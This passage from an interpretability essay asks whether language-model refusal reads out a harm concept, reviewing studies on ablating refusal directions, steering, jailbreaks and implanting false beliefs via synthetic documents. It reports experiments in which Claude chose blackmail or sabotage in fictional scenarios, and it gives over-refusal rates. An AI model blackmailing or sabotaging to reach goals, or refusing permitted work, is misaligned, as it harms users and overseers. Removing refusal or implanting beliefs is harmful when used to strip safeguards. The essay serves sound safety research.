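The sets of text varied in size across tasks, but Maskey and colleagues report that the model treated even identical text differently when the task changed. A switch that responds only to alarming words can't explain this. A readout could, if the model represents translating a violent sentence as more harmful than shuffling its words. So could a switch with more complicated triggers, such as alarming text combined with certain tasks. Deciding between them would require measuring the harm value on the same requests, because a model might refuse some of them while representing them as harmless.

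Maskey and colleagues looked instead at the directions that separate refused from answered requests. In Llama, one direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions for harmful requests across tasks, but only 46.9% for over-refusals. They concluded that correct refusals share a single direction, while the direction for over-refusals varies by task.

Their replication weakens the second half of that conclusion. The corresponding figures were 78.9% and 74.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B, so the gap is large only in Llama. Even in Llama, ablating the general refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Over-refusals therefore seem to depend partly on the same direction as correct refusals. This is compatible with both a readout that receives a mistaken harm signal and a switch whose triggers are too broad.

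### Training with reasons

A model's behavior might follow a concept further if the model learns why it should avoid something than if it only sees examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios where the model could reach its goal through an unethical act such as blackmail or sabotage. The model acted unethically in 22% of cases.

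They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated responses to such scenarios with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it also discussed its values and obligations. This training reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

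A quite different dataset worked just as well with 3 million tokens. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so it never has to decide whether to commit the act itself. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior than the models trained on scenarios. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrites each response to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate rose to 19%.

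This is an impressive extension, from giving advice in a chat to acting alone. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice data teaches ethical reasoning, but they acknowledge lacking complete mechanistic explanations for several of their results. The behavior might now be a readout of an ethical concept. Or the training might have built a second, broader set of triggers, as in network C, which extends to new cases exactly as well as A does. The responses with reasons may also differ from the others in tone, length and level of detail, since rewriting a response can change these too.

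A small experiment suggests how much such incidental differences can matter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to put its answers to math questions in a box, to imitate the Claude result. They then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift advice.

| Training data | Boxed answers outside math |
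|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples, each starting with "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| Examples, each starting with a neutral sentence | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence described the question only as one of a larger set of problems. It gave no reason for boxing anything, yet it produced 62% of the improvement (52.2 of 84.2 percentage points). Other neutral sentences had smaller effects, with rates as low as 21.5%. The researchers have no explanation for the effect, but it shows that training can make a behavior extend much further without connecting it to a relevant concept.

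The content of the reason also mattered, since only the true reason made the behavior nearly universal. In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained models to give weight to animal suffering. Training on responses with explicit reasons about animals produced more concern than training on responses that made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons, and the trained model still answered a programming question normally. We would expect these results if the behavior had become attached to the concept, but the model could also have learned a good set of cues for when animals are relevant, and only a revision test would distinguish the two.

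### Do behaviors follow implanted beliefs?

Revision tests do exist for factual beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, one at a time, and examined how widely each one affected its behavior. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tried three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store the fact, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

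The tests measured behavior that the documents never demonstrated. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Across 24 false facts, models trained on documents or given the system prompt usually acted on the new belief, while directly edited models mostly did not. Only beliefs learned from documents generally survived when a second model argued against them for four turns.

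Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations to separate true from false statements about unrelated subjects. These probes generally classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. Implanting a belief can therefore change both the internal representation and behaviors that nobody trained, which is the result a revision test should give for a readout.

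The exceptions were mostly beliefs that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A revision test therefore needs to check that the concept really changed, preferably in several tasks, before unchanged refusal can count against a readout.

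Work on ripple effects makes the same point about direct edits. A ripple effect is a change in related facts after one fact is edited. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), changing the president of the United States should also change the First Lady, but not the capital or the currency. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes facts that follow logically from the edit as the hardest category.

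The scores are low even for a strong editing method. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues used, on 100 edits involving well-known subjects. The edited models applied the new fact to other names for the same subject every time, but they got facts that followed logically from it right only 21% of the time. They scored 48% and 0% on two measures that require combining the new fact with another. If someone edited "this practice is harmful" into a model this way and refusal didn't change, the edit might have been too shallow to affect refusal.

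A belief supplied in the prompt is easier to turn on and off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents so that it believes whatever facts its prompt lists. The beliefs were stronger than those from prompting the original model, but weaker under push-back than beliefs trained in with 10,000 documents per fact. This method suits a revision test because the same weights produce refusal with and without the belief. But the prompt contains a sentence about the new fact, and a switch could respond to the words in that sentence.

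### Changing what a model treats as harmful

Success with facts about cakes is only weak evidence about refusal, because oven temperatures are a very different subject from harm. Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts and not normative beliefs. A model may also use its factual knowledge in code and estimates through general reasoning, whereas it learns most of its refusal behavior in separate safety training.

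In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) made more than 1,200 direct edits to models' moral judgments. One edit changed the judgment that cheating on an exam shows "dishonesty" to say that it shows "creativity". A light form of fine-tuning carried the new judgment to 86% of paraphrases of the action and 93% of paraphrases of the wording that links action and judgment. For ROME, a direct editing method, the figures were 27% and 79%. Ripa and Davies also checked that other judgments stayed the same, but they didn't test whether the edited models acted differently. Their main model, GPT2-XL, has no safety training, so it has no refusals that could change with an edit.

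Kutasov and colleagues tested behavior more directly. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail in their scenarios fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. A model's behavior can evidently follow norms it has only read about. But the training texts also describe how AIs behave, so they may change the model's predictions about its own behavior without changing its concept of harm.

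OLMo-3's training history is a poor test of whether a behavior follows changes in a concept. Reblitz-Richardson found that the first stage of fine-tuning after pretraining rotated the model's moral subspace by about 40 degrees, and that later stages barely moved it. But the refusal direction was largely a product of post-training. Its cosine with the corresponding direction in the base model was only 0.155, so there was no established refusal mechanism that could have followed the rotation. A rotation also changes where the model stores a concept without necessarily changing which things fall under it.

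There seems to be no published experiment that changes what a model treats as harmful and then tests whether refusal follows, though the tools for one are available. Suppose researchers choose something that a model treats as acceptable, such as posting a photograph of a neighbor's front door. They generate thousands of documents from a world where everyone agrees that this seriously harms the people who live in the house. The documents never show an assistant refusing anything, never discuss AI, and avoid the usual vocabulary of danger. Unlike the solvent, the door is no more dangerous than before, so the documents change what counts as harm.

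After training, the researchers first check whether the concept has changed. If it has, the model should say that posting such photographs is harmful, warn a user who mentions doing it, and condemn a character who does it in a story. Requests for help with it should also have a higher value along the harm direction. If none of this happens, the researchers can't conclude anything about refusal from the experiment.

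They then measure the refusal direction and count refusals when users ask for a caption for such a photograph. They also test requests that should be unaffected, such as captions for pictures of mountains, to check whether the training has made the model more cautious in general. They train a second model on documents about front doors that leave out the moral claim, to control for the effect of training on so much text about doors.

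If refusal increases, the last step is to set the harm feature back to the value it has in the second model. In a readout like network A, refusal should fall again. If it stays high, the training probably changed refusal directly, or the model has another harm feature. Training only the layers before the one where the refusal value appears would reduce but not eliminate the risk of changing refusal directly, since those layers may contain part of the refusal mechanism.

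If the harm value rises and refusal doesn't, refusal is probably not a readout of that harm feature. It could be a switch with simple triggers, as in B, or a separate calculation of the old concept, as in C. An extension test on the old concept would help distinguish them.

The reverse experiment would use documents to teach the model that something it now refuses is harmless, then test whether refusal also disappears when the concept no longer applies.

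### Following a concept in the wrong direction

A readout can incorporate new information, but it isn't always the better design because it also follows the concept when the concept gets worse.

| Change in the model's concept | Readout | Free-standing switch |
|---|---|---|
| It correctly learns that a practice is harmful | Starts refusing | Keeps answering unless an old trigger is present |
| It correctly learns that a practice is harmless | Stops refusing | Keeps refusing if an old trigger is present |
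| It comes to believe that vaccines are harmful | Starts refusing to help with vaccination | Keeps helping |
| It comes to believe that fraud is harmless | Stops refusing to help with fraud | Keeps refusing if an old trigger is present |

In the toy networks, suppose that bad training data reduce the harm unit to a detector of dangerous words (h = k). Network A then refuses the question about killing a computer process, but C still answers it because its second unit computes the original concept. If training instead disabled the harm unit (h = 0 for every request), A would answer every request, while B and C would refuse the same requests as before. A developer worried mainly about the concept degrading would have reason to prefer C, even though it fails the revision test.

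It is unclear which changes are likely in practice. Slocum and colleagues found it hard to implant beliefs that contradict basic knowledge, and a model's belief that fraud is harmful may be similarly well supported. They found beliefs about obscure or recent matters easier to change. If harm concepts behave the same way, a readout would be most likely to go wrong on new products, new practices and unfamiliar risks. A switch is also least likely to have a trigger in these cases.

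## Can the behavior be lost while the concept survives, and the reverse?

When the harm unit in the toy networks is disabled, A and D stop refusing, while B and C behave as before. In an ablation dissociation test, researchers remove either the concept or the behavior and check whether the other survives. Neuropsychologists have used brain injuries to draw conclusions about the mind in this way since the 1950s, and much of their long dispute over the method also applies to neural networks.

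### Patients with opposite losses

In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed a one-way dissociation in which damage to the temporal lobes impairs telling things apart by sight but not by touch. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that Teuber thought this might show only that sight is more vulnerable than touch to damage in that area. If damage somewhere else impaired touch and spared sight, the two cases would form a double dissociation, which Teuber considered much stronger evidence. Neuropsychologists later used double dissociations to argue for separate components of the mind, and Tim Shallice examined that argument in detail in a 1988 book.

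Two patients with memory problems show how the reasoning works. The first, HM, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. His case fitted well with the leading theory at the time, which held that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory, because the surgery may have damaged only the long-term stage.

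KF had the opposite problem after a head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits he heard, but he learned new pairs of words normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Shallice about KF, he said this was "theoretically impossible". If everything had to pass through short-term memory, KF should have lost long-term memory too. The case led researchers to favor theories with a second route into long-term memory.

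If refusal is a readout of harm, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful before it refuses, just as the old theory of memory held that information enters short-term memory before long-term memory. The patient KF counted against that theory because he could form long-term memories despite a damaged short-term memory. A model that still refuses harmful requests after it stops recognizing harm would likewise count against the readout account. A model that recognizes harmful requests but can't refuse them is consistent with the account. It resembles the patient HM, who kept his short-term memory but couldn't form new long-term memories.

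### Which loss distinguishes the toy networks?

We call the toy networks' report of harm their judgment. It comes from the harm unit h. The table shows what happens on a harmful request (k = 1, m = 1) when we set either b or h to 0.

| Network | Judgment without b | Refusal without b | Judgment without h | Refusal without h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Survives | Lost | Lost | **Lost** |
| B | Survives | Lost | Lost | **Survives** |
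| C | Survives | Lost | Lost | **Survives** |
| D, persona off | Survives | Lost | Lost | **Lost** |

Removing the behavior direction b has the same effect in every network. So if a model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after a researcher ablates its refusal direction, that isn't evidence that refusal is a switch. It shows that the model's judgment of harm doesn't depend on refusal, which is true whether refusal is a readout or a switch.

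Removing h is the informative test because refusal disappears in A, where it is a readout of h, and survives in B and C, where it isn't. But the test can't distinguish a crude switch like B from a separate calculation of harm like C. In the network halfway between A and B, removing h lowers b from 1 to 0.5.

Removing h is also one way to test causal dependence. Ablation dissociation further requires checking whether the model can still judge which requests are harmful, to see if the concept is gone. If the model still judges them correctly after the ablation, some of its harm representation has survived, so continued refusal is weak evidence that refusal can occur without the concept.

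### Opposite losses in a single system

Shallice argued that a one-way dissociation may only show that one task is harder than the other. For example, a patient who can read common words but not the harder, rare ones probably doesn't have a separate system for each. Shallice called such cases resource artefacts.

The same thing can happen in a model that uses one harm value for both judgment and refusal. Suppose it judges a request harmful when the value is above 3 and refuses when it is above 6. A typical harmful request has the value 10. If an ablation halves this to 5, the model will still judge the request harmful but will answer it. Refusal and judgment then seem independent, although both depend on the same value.

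Even a single system that performs two tasks can produce two opposite dissociations. This can happen when performance on Task I holds up under mild damage but then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily.

| Patient | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| B, severe damage | 5% | 20% |

Patient A can do better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B can show the reverse pattern, even though A outperforms B on both tasks. Shallice therefore looked for a crossover, in which each patient outperforms the other on one task. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can't produce a crossover, provided that more damage never improves performance.

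A crossover still doesn't establish separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Removing 20% of the connections from spelling to meaning mainly impaired abstract words. Removing 70% of the connections to a "clean-up" circuit, which refines the network's first approximation of the meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. The network used both parts for both kinds of word, but it relied more on the clean-up circuit for concrete words because they have more semantic features in this model.

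Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that this is mostly a disagreement about the word "module", since Plaut did damage two different places that contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria also found that many double dissociations in small networks disappear in larger ones, because one unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network to chance results in the tails of a bell curve, so a researcher who damages a network often enough and reports the most striking cases will find losses in both directions.

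Dunn and Kirsner object to the inference itself in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988), because a single process can mimic both one-way and double dissociations. They propose looking for a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, in which some changes move performance on two tasks in the same direction and others move it in opposite directions. They return to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Kadlec and van Rooij regard a reversed association as sufficient to infer at least two processes. But network A also has two processes, one computing h and one computing b, so even a reversed association can't show that refusal is a switch.

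The most reasonable answer to the critics is Davies's view that a double dissociation never proves two components are separate but, like other scientific evidence, can support one explanation over others. For refusal, the main competing explanations are a chain from harm to refusal and two separate paths. A loss like KF's favors separate paths, even without an agreed definition of a module.

### Practical problems with ablating networks

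Researchers can damage the same network as many times as they like, which is a great advantage over working with patients. Three problems remain.

Removing one direction may eliminate most of one ability but only a little of another. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Ablating one direction of each kind would then remove more of the model's refusal than of its harm representation. If refusal survived the loss of a single harm direction, that might be because most of the harm representation had survived too.

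**Self-repair.** Neuropsychologists usually assume that an injury can remove parts of the mind but can't add new ones. Patients may still find another way to do a task with the parts they have left. A transformer can do something similar within a single run, because later layers compute their updates from whatever the earlier layers have left in the stream. Suppose a network has a backup harm unit that is active only when the main one fails:

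h₂ = max(0, k + m − 1 − h₁), with b = h₁ + h₂

On a harmful request, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so b is 1. If we set h₁ to 0, h₂ rises to 1 and b stays at 1. If the judgment uses only h₁, the model then loses the judgment but still refuses, as a switch would. If we also hold h₂ at its normal value of 0, b falls to 0, which shows that b depends on h₁.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to test whether language models can lose comprehension and production separately, but concluded that the planned test was impossible. The comprehension test checked whether the model gave the right word a higher probability than one wrong word, and the production test checked whether the right word was the most probable of all. A model that passes the production test must therefore pass the comprehension test, so these tests can't show a model losing comprehension while keeping production,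 whatever is inside the model. Both scores also included the probability of the right word, which explained most of the variation in each and made the two abilities look connected.

Saldaña Ulloa also had trouble with unequal damage. A few ablations did far more harm than the rest, and the usual ways of putting two kinds of damage on one scale let the larger kind dominate. Converting the scores to ranks solved this, but ranks have a maximum, and chance results already reached it.

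Tests of harm and refusal can also overlap, since both often depend on the first word of the reply. If a model answers "No" when asked whether a request is harmful, it may have judged the request harmless, or it may have started to refuse.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* comes closer than most work to testing both cases, though it uses steering instead of ablation. Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse much less often when the formatting tokens after the user's message are missing, which suggested that the model may form its refusal at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

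Researchers sorted requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones served as reference clusters. The researchers then examined which cluster the other two groups, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, were closer to.

| Mismatched requests | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
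|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations group by harm at the end of the instruction, but by what the model is about to do at the end of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues checked neighboring tokens, the last token of the instruction was the only one where both harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were grouped by harm in every model they tested.

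They then used difference-in-means to extract a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the harm direction represented harm.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests this with a reply-inversion task. Each prompt contains a request, followed by a question about whether it could cause harm and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is therefore an agreeable word for a harmful request and a word typical of refusals for a harmless one. The paper's conference slides illustrate the results with requests to make a cake and to make a bomb.

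| Request | Direction added | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Harm | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Harm, reversed | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | Certainly | No |

The first row is the best evidence in the study. The harm direction pushed the model toward "Certainly", whereas a direction that merely contained some refusal would have pushed it toward "No". So the harm direction probably changes the model's representation of how harmful the request is.

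### A chain or two separate codes?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models encode harm and refusal separately, and that the refusal direction mostly represents "shallow refusal signals rather than fundamental harmfulness". But a chain from harm to refusal would produce the same steering results. In network A, raising h changes both the judgment and the refusal, while raising b changes only the refusal, because b comes last. The refusal value in A would look shallow by this test even though harm completely determines it.

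Two representations can be distinct even when one sets the value of the other. A fuel gauge is separate from the tank, and moving the needle doesn't add fuel, but the fuel level still determines the reading. The study gives good evidence that the representations are distinct, but not about whether refusal is a readout of the concept.

Steering with the harm direction gives more helpful evidence. In B and C, raising h changes the judgment but not the refusal. The models in the study refused when researchers added the harm direction. This result favors A, or D with the persona off.

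B could produce the same result if the harm direction also included some of the dangerous-word feature k. Adding the direction would then change the judgment through h and cause refusal through k. The clusters are some evidence against this, because harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words, yet at the end of the instruction they were closer to the harmless cluster. A direction built from requests with matched wording would guard against it better.

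The last row of the table weakens the claim that steering with refusal leaves judgment unchanged. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This is probably because the direction made words like "No" more likely in any context, since it would be odd if it made the model think bombs were harmless. The same effect could have hidden a change of judgment on the cake request, because the model would have answered "No" even if it had come to see the cake as dangerous.

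A commenter on the online summary of the study pointed out that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting refusal tokens, and that if the prompt didn't ask for "No" or "Certainly", steering could produce a mixture of answers like "No" and real refusals. A cleaner task would use neutral letters as answers, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, and swap their meanings halfway through.

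Attempts to replicate the harm steering have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But with steering vectors of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's judgments and pushed its answers toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The chain explanation requires harm steering to change judgments, so it has less support in Llama.

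### What the mismatched requests add

Network A can't produce mismatched requests because b always equals h. A readout with a threshold can produce some, since a model might accept a harmful request whose harm signal is unusually weak. But if refusal depended only on whether one harm value passed a fixed threshold, every refused request would have a higher harm value than every accepted one.

Suppose a model accepts harmful requests with a harm value of 7 and refuses harmless requests with a value of 4. It can't be refusing simply because the value exceeds a threshold, since any threshold low enough to refuse the 4s would also refuse the 7s. The clusters at the end of the instruction suggest this kind of reversal, because the accepted requests resembled harmful ones and the refused requests resembled harmless ones. Something other than this harm signal must help determine refusal, perhaps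 a blocking feature as in D for the accepted requests and alarming words as in B for the refused ones.

Successful jailbreaks provide similar evidence, because they suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal remained large for some types of jailbreak. Training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which was 75% accurate on requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. In all these cases, refusal fails while the harm concept survives, so they show that the concept isn't sufficient for refusal, but not that it's unnecessary.

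Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own account. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm, but wrongly, which would explain why the model accepts some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. Refusal could then exactly match a revised and mistaken estimate of harm. They answer this objection mainly with the reply-inversion results, so using neutral letters would strengthen their answer as well.

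We also can't use the mismatched requests to estimate how much refusal depends on things other than harm, because Zhao and colleagues chose requests where harm and refusal disagreed. If a model's refusals follow harm on 98% of requests, the mismatched requests show only what happens on the other 2%, and refusal may still be mostly a readout of harm.

### Removing refusal from OLMo-3 and Llama

Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B reduced its refusal rate from 25% to 0%. Reblitz-Richardson reports that moral judgment was essentially unchanged, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75, and that a probe still detected moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy. This is a clean one-way dissociation, but all four toy networks show the same kind. The moral judgment scores also cover right and wrong in general, which involve more than harm.

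In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the refusal direction in the same way lowered moral judgment accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, and stronger ablations lowered it further. Random ablations left accuracy at about 0.747, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. If the task was a choice between two equally common answers, guessing would score 0.5, and the ablation removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

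A pure chain like network A doesn't predict this loss, because b doesn't influence h. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the loss to Llama computing refusal early, while it is still using broad moral content, so that removing the refusal direction also removes some of that content. Alternatively, Llama's judgments may partly depend on its tendency to refuse, much as someone might decide that an act is wrong after noticing their own reluctance to help with it.

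The angle between the directions did not predict this difference. At the last token before the model replies, the directions for refusal and moral judgment have a cosine of 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama. They are slightly closer to perpendicular in Llama, the model where ablating one damages the other.

Refusal can be removed without damaging the concept in OLMo-3 but not in Llama. That difference doesn't establish that refusal is a switch in OLMo-3 or a readout in Llama. Neuropsychologists are cautious about joint losses because two separate systems may sit so close together in the brain that one injury usually damages both. Directions in a network can overlap in a similar way. The patching experiments are better evidence that refusal in Llama depends on moral content, because they changed that content and measured the effect on refusal.

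### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2

The selective ablations in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* amount to a double dissociation between refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". Khindkar and Povarova identified 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with each category and set them to zero at layer 20.

| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
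|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This is the crossover that Shallice asked for, so different amounts of damage to a single refusal mechanism can't explain it. Removing random features had no effect. But each category had at most 20 test prompts, and the second half of the dissociation is weaker than it looks. The classifier counted deflections as refusals only if they used certain phrases. When a language model graded the replies, removing the self-reference features cut outright refusals from 65% to 40%, mainly by turning them into deflections. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, the average rose by only 0.20 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55), compared with 0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) for harmful requests.

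Khindkar and Povarova consider whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed a shared one. They favor the first explanation because the features take effect at different depths. But two detectors could also develop at different depths. At layer 31, removing the harmful-request features also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as we would expect if the two detectors shared a final step.

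Neither explanation distinguishes a readout from a switch, because the researchers didn't test the model's judgment of harm. The harmful-request features may include the harm concept, in which case the ablation removed h, or they may belong to refusal, in which case it removed b. When the researchers removed features at layer 31, the model sometimes stopped saying that it could not help and instead warned that the request was dangerous or that sarin is highly toxic, which suggests that some of the concept survived.

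### How separate is separate enough?

Studies of language outside safety show why a dissociation needs a comparison. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, asked whether models separate formal skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, as neuroscientists have argued the human brain does. They looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit is the smallest part of the network that reproduces the model's behavior on a task when everything else is disabled.

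Circuits for different formal tasks, such as grammar, overlapped about as little with one another as with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning. The low overlap between formal and functional circuits therefore doesn't by itself show a dissociation between the two kinds of task.

Hanna and colleagues got a different result with a second measure, which tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Two circuits can therefore do similar work with mostly different parts, as the harm unit and the refusal unit do in network C.

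The comparison within each group can easily be applied to refusal. Suppose ablating a refusal direction leaves a model's judgment of harm intact. Researchers could also ablate the direction behind one judgment of harm, such as whether a request is dangerous, and test whether the model can still make another, such as whether a character in a story is doing harm. If judgments of harm separate from one another just as easily, the separation between harm and refusal is not unusual.

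Hanna and colleagues also warn that replacing a component with its average value, though less disruptive than setting it to zero, can still move activations outside their normal range.

### Removing harm and keeping refusal

None of these experiments completes the decisive test, which is to remove a model's concept of harm, confirm that it can no longer judge what is harmful, and then count refusals. Zhao and colleagues came close when they reversed the harm direction and the model stopped calling a bomb harmful. The next step would be to give the model the bomb request itself under the same intervention and see whether it still refused.

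A thorough version would remove harm directions that together cover many categories of risk, at the end of the instruction and at every later token. The model would then use neutral letters to label requests as harmful or harmless, and researchers would train a new probe to look for any remaining information about harm. If the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the researchers would need to remove more before testing refusal.

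If refusals disappeared along with the model's judgment of harm, the researchers would have to show that they hadn't simply broken its ability to refuse. Adding the refusal direction should still produce refusals. The researchers could also test questions about the system prompt, since refusals of those questions have little to do with harm. If the model still refused them but answered harmful requests, the lost judgment of harm would be the best explanation, and refusal of harmful requests would look like a readout of that judgment.

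If the model lost its ability to judge harm but still refused harmful requests, it would be the counterpart of KF. Its refusals could then come from a switch that responds to words, a separate calculation of harm as in network C, or a readout of a harm feature that the ablation missed. An extension test on the damaged model would help distinguish the word-based switch from the other two.

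## Is the behavior a module of its own?

Researchers use "module" in at least four senses, which matters because people often take a double dissociation as evidence for two separate modules. A refusal mechanism can be a module in one sense but not another, and some of the senses have little to do with whether refusal is a readout of harm.

### Four senses of "module"

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within each room, where temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly across the building. One can test a neural network for this by comparing the links within groups of units with the links between groups.

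Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) uses a different criterion, encapsulation. A process is encapsulated if information held elsewhere in the mind can't reach it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads on two equal lines make one look longer, and it still looks longer after you have measured both. In a network, we can test for encapsulation by changing other information, such as the character the model is playing, and checking whether the process gives a different result.

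The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward studied mechanisms that one can disrupt independently. If a causal model has one equation for each mechanism, interfering with one equation should leave the others unchanged. For a network, this means fixing one variable and checking whether the other variables still follow the same rules.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg counted two processes as separate modules if each can change without the other changing. To show this, he looked for one factor that affects only the first process and another that affects only the second. For a language model, the factors could be two kinds of training, one that changes only refusal and one that changes only the concept of harm.

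### Separate in one direction only

Disrupting and modifying give different results for network A, where b = h. If we fix h at 0, b still follows the rule b = h, so Hausman and Woodward's condition holds. But the network now answers harmful requests, so changing the concept has changed the behavior. Lowering the h-to-b weight from 1 to 0 changes the behavior without changing the concept, because the network then answers every request but still reports correctly which ones are harmful.

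Modularity in Simon's sense is usually measured with a modularity score, which is the share of links that lie inside groups minus the share we would expect if the same units had their links placed at random. We leave out the inputs k and m, and put the harm unit h and the output that reports harm in one group, and b and the output that refuses in the other. Network A has three links, two of which lie inside a group. Each group has half of the link ends, so we would expect ¼ + ¼ = ½ of the links to lie inside a group by chance. The score is 2/3 − 1/2, or 0.17. Networks B and C have no link from h to b, so they score 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Network D scores 0.22 if we count the persona feature as part of the behavior's group.

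| Network | Modularity score | Is refusal encapsulated from harm? | Can we disrupt each rule alone? | Can we change refusal without harm? | Can we change harm without refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | No | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| B | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| C | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| D, persona off | 0.22 | No | Yes | Yes | **No** |

By Sternberg's definition, refusal and harm are not separate modules in A, because he requires that each can be changed without changing the other. Someone who tried changing only refusal would conclude that they are separate, and most experiments on refusal test only that change.

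Every network in the table passes Hausman and Woodward's test. So does any network of this kind if we treat each unit as a variable, because fixing one unit's activation doesn't change another unit's weights. Badly chosen variables can fail the test. In the circuit that Geiger and colleagues redescribed, fixing one of the new variables meant rewriting two parts of the real circuit at once. Independent disruptability is therefore a useful check on how we have divided up a model before we ask whether one part is a readout of another.

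Saying that refusal is encapsulated from harm means that it does not causally depend on harm, so testing for encapsulation adds nothing new about harm. The test is more useful for finding out what else refusal depends on.

The modularity score separates A from B and C only because these networks are so small. If each group had 1,000 internal links and a single link ran between the groups, the score would be 0.4995, compared with 0.5 without that link. Yet that one link could be enough to make refusal a perfect readout of harm.

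### How modular are the weights of a language model?

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) measured the links between components in seven models, from GPT-2 small to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, using only their weights. The measure extends the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues to every pair of components where one could write something that the other reads. It runs from 0 to 1, and for two single directions it equals the absolute value of their cosine. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, two random directions would typically score about 0.036.

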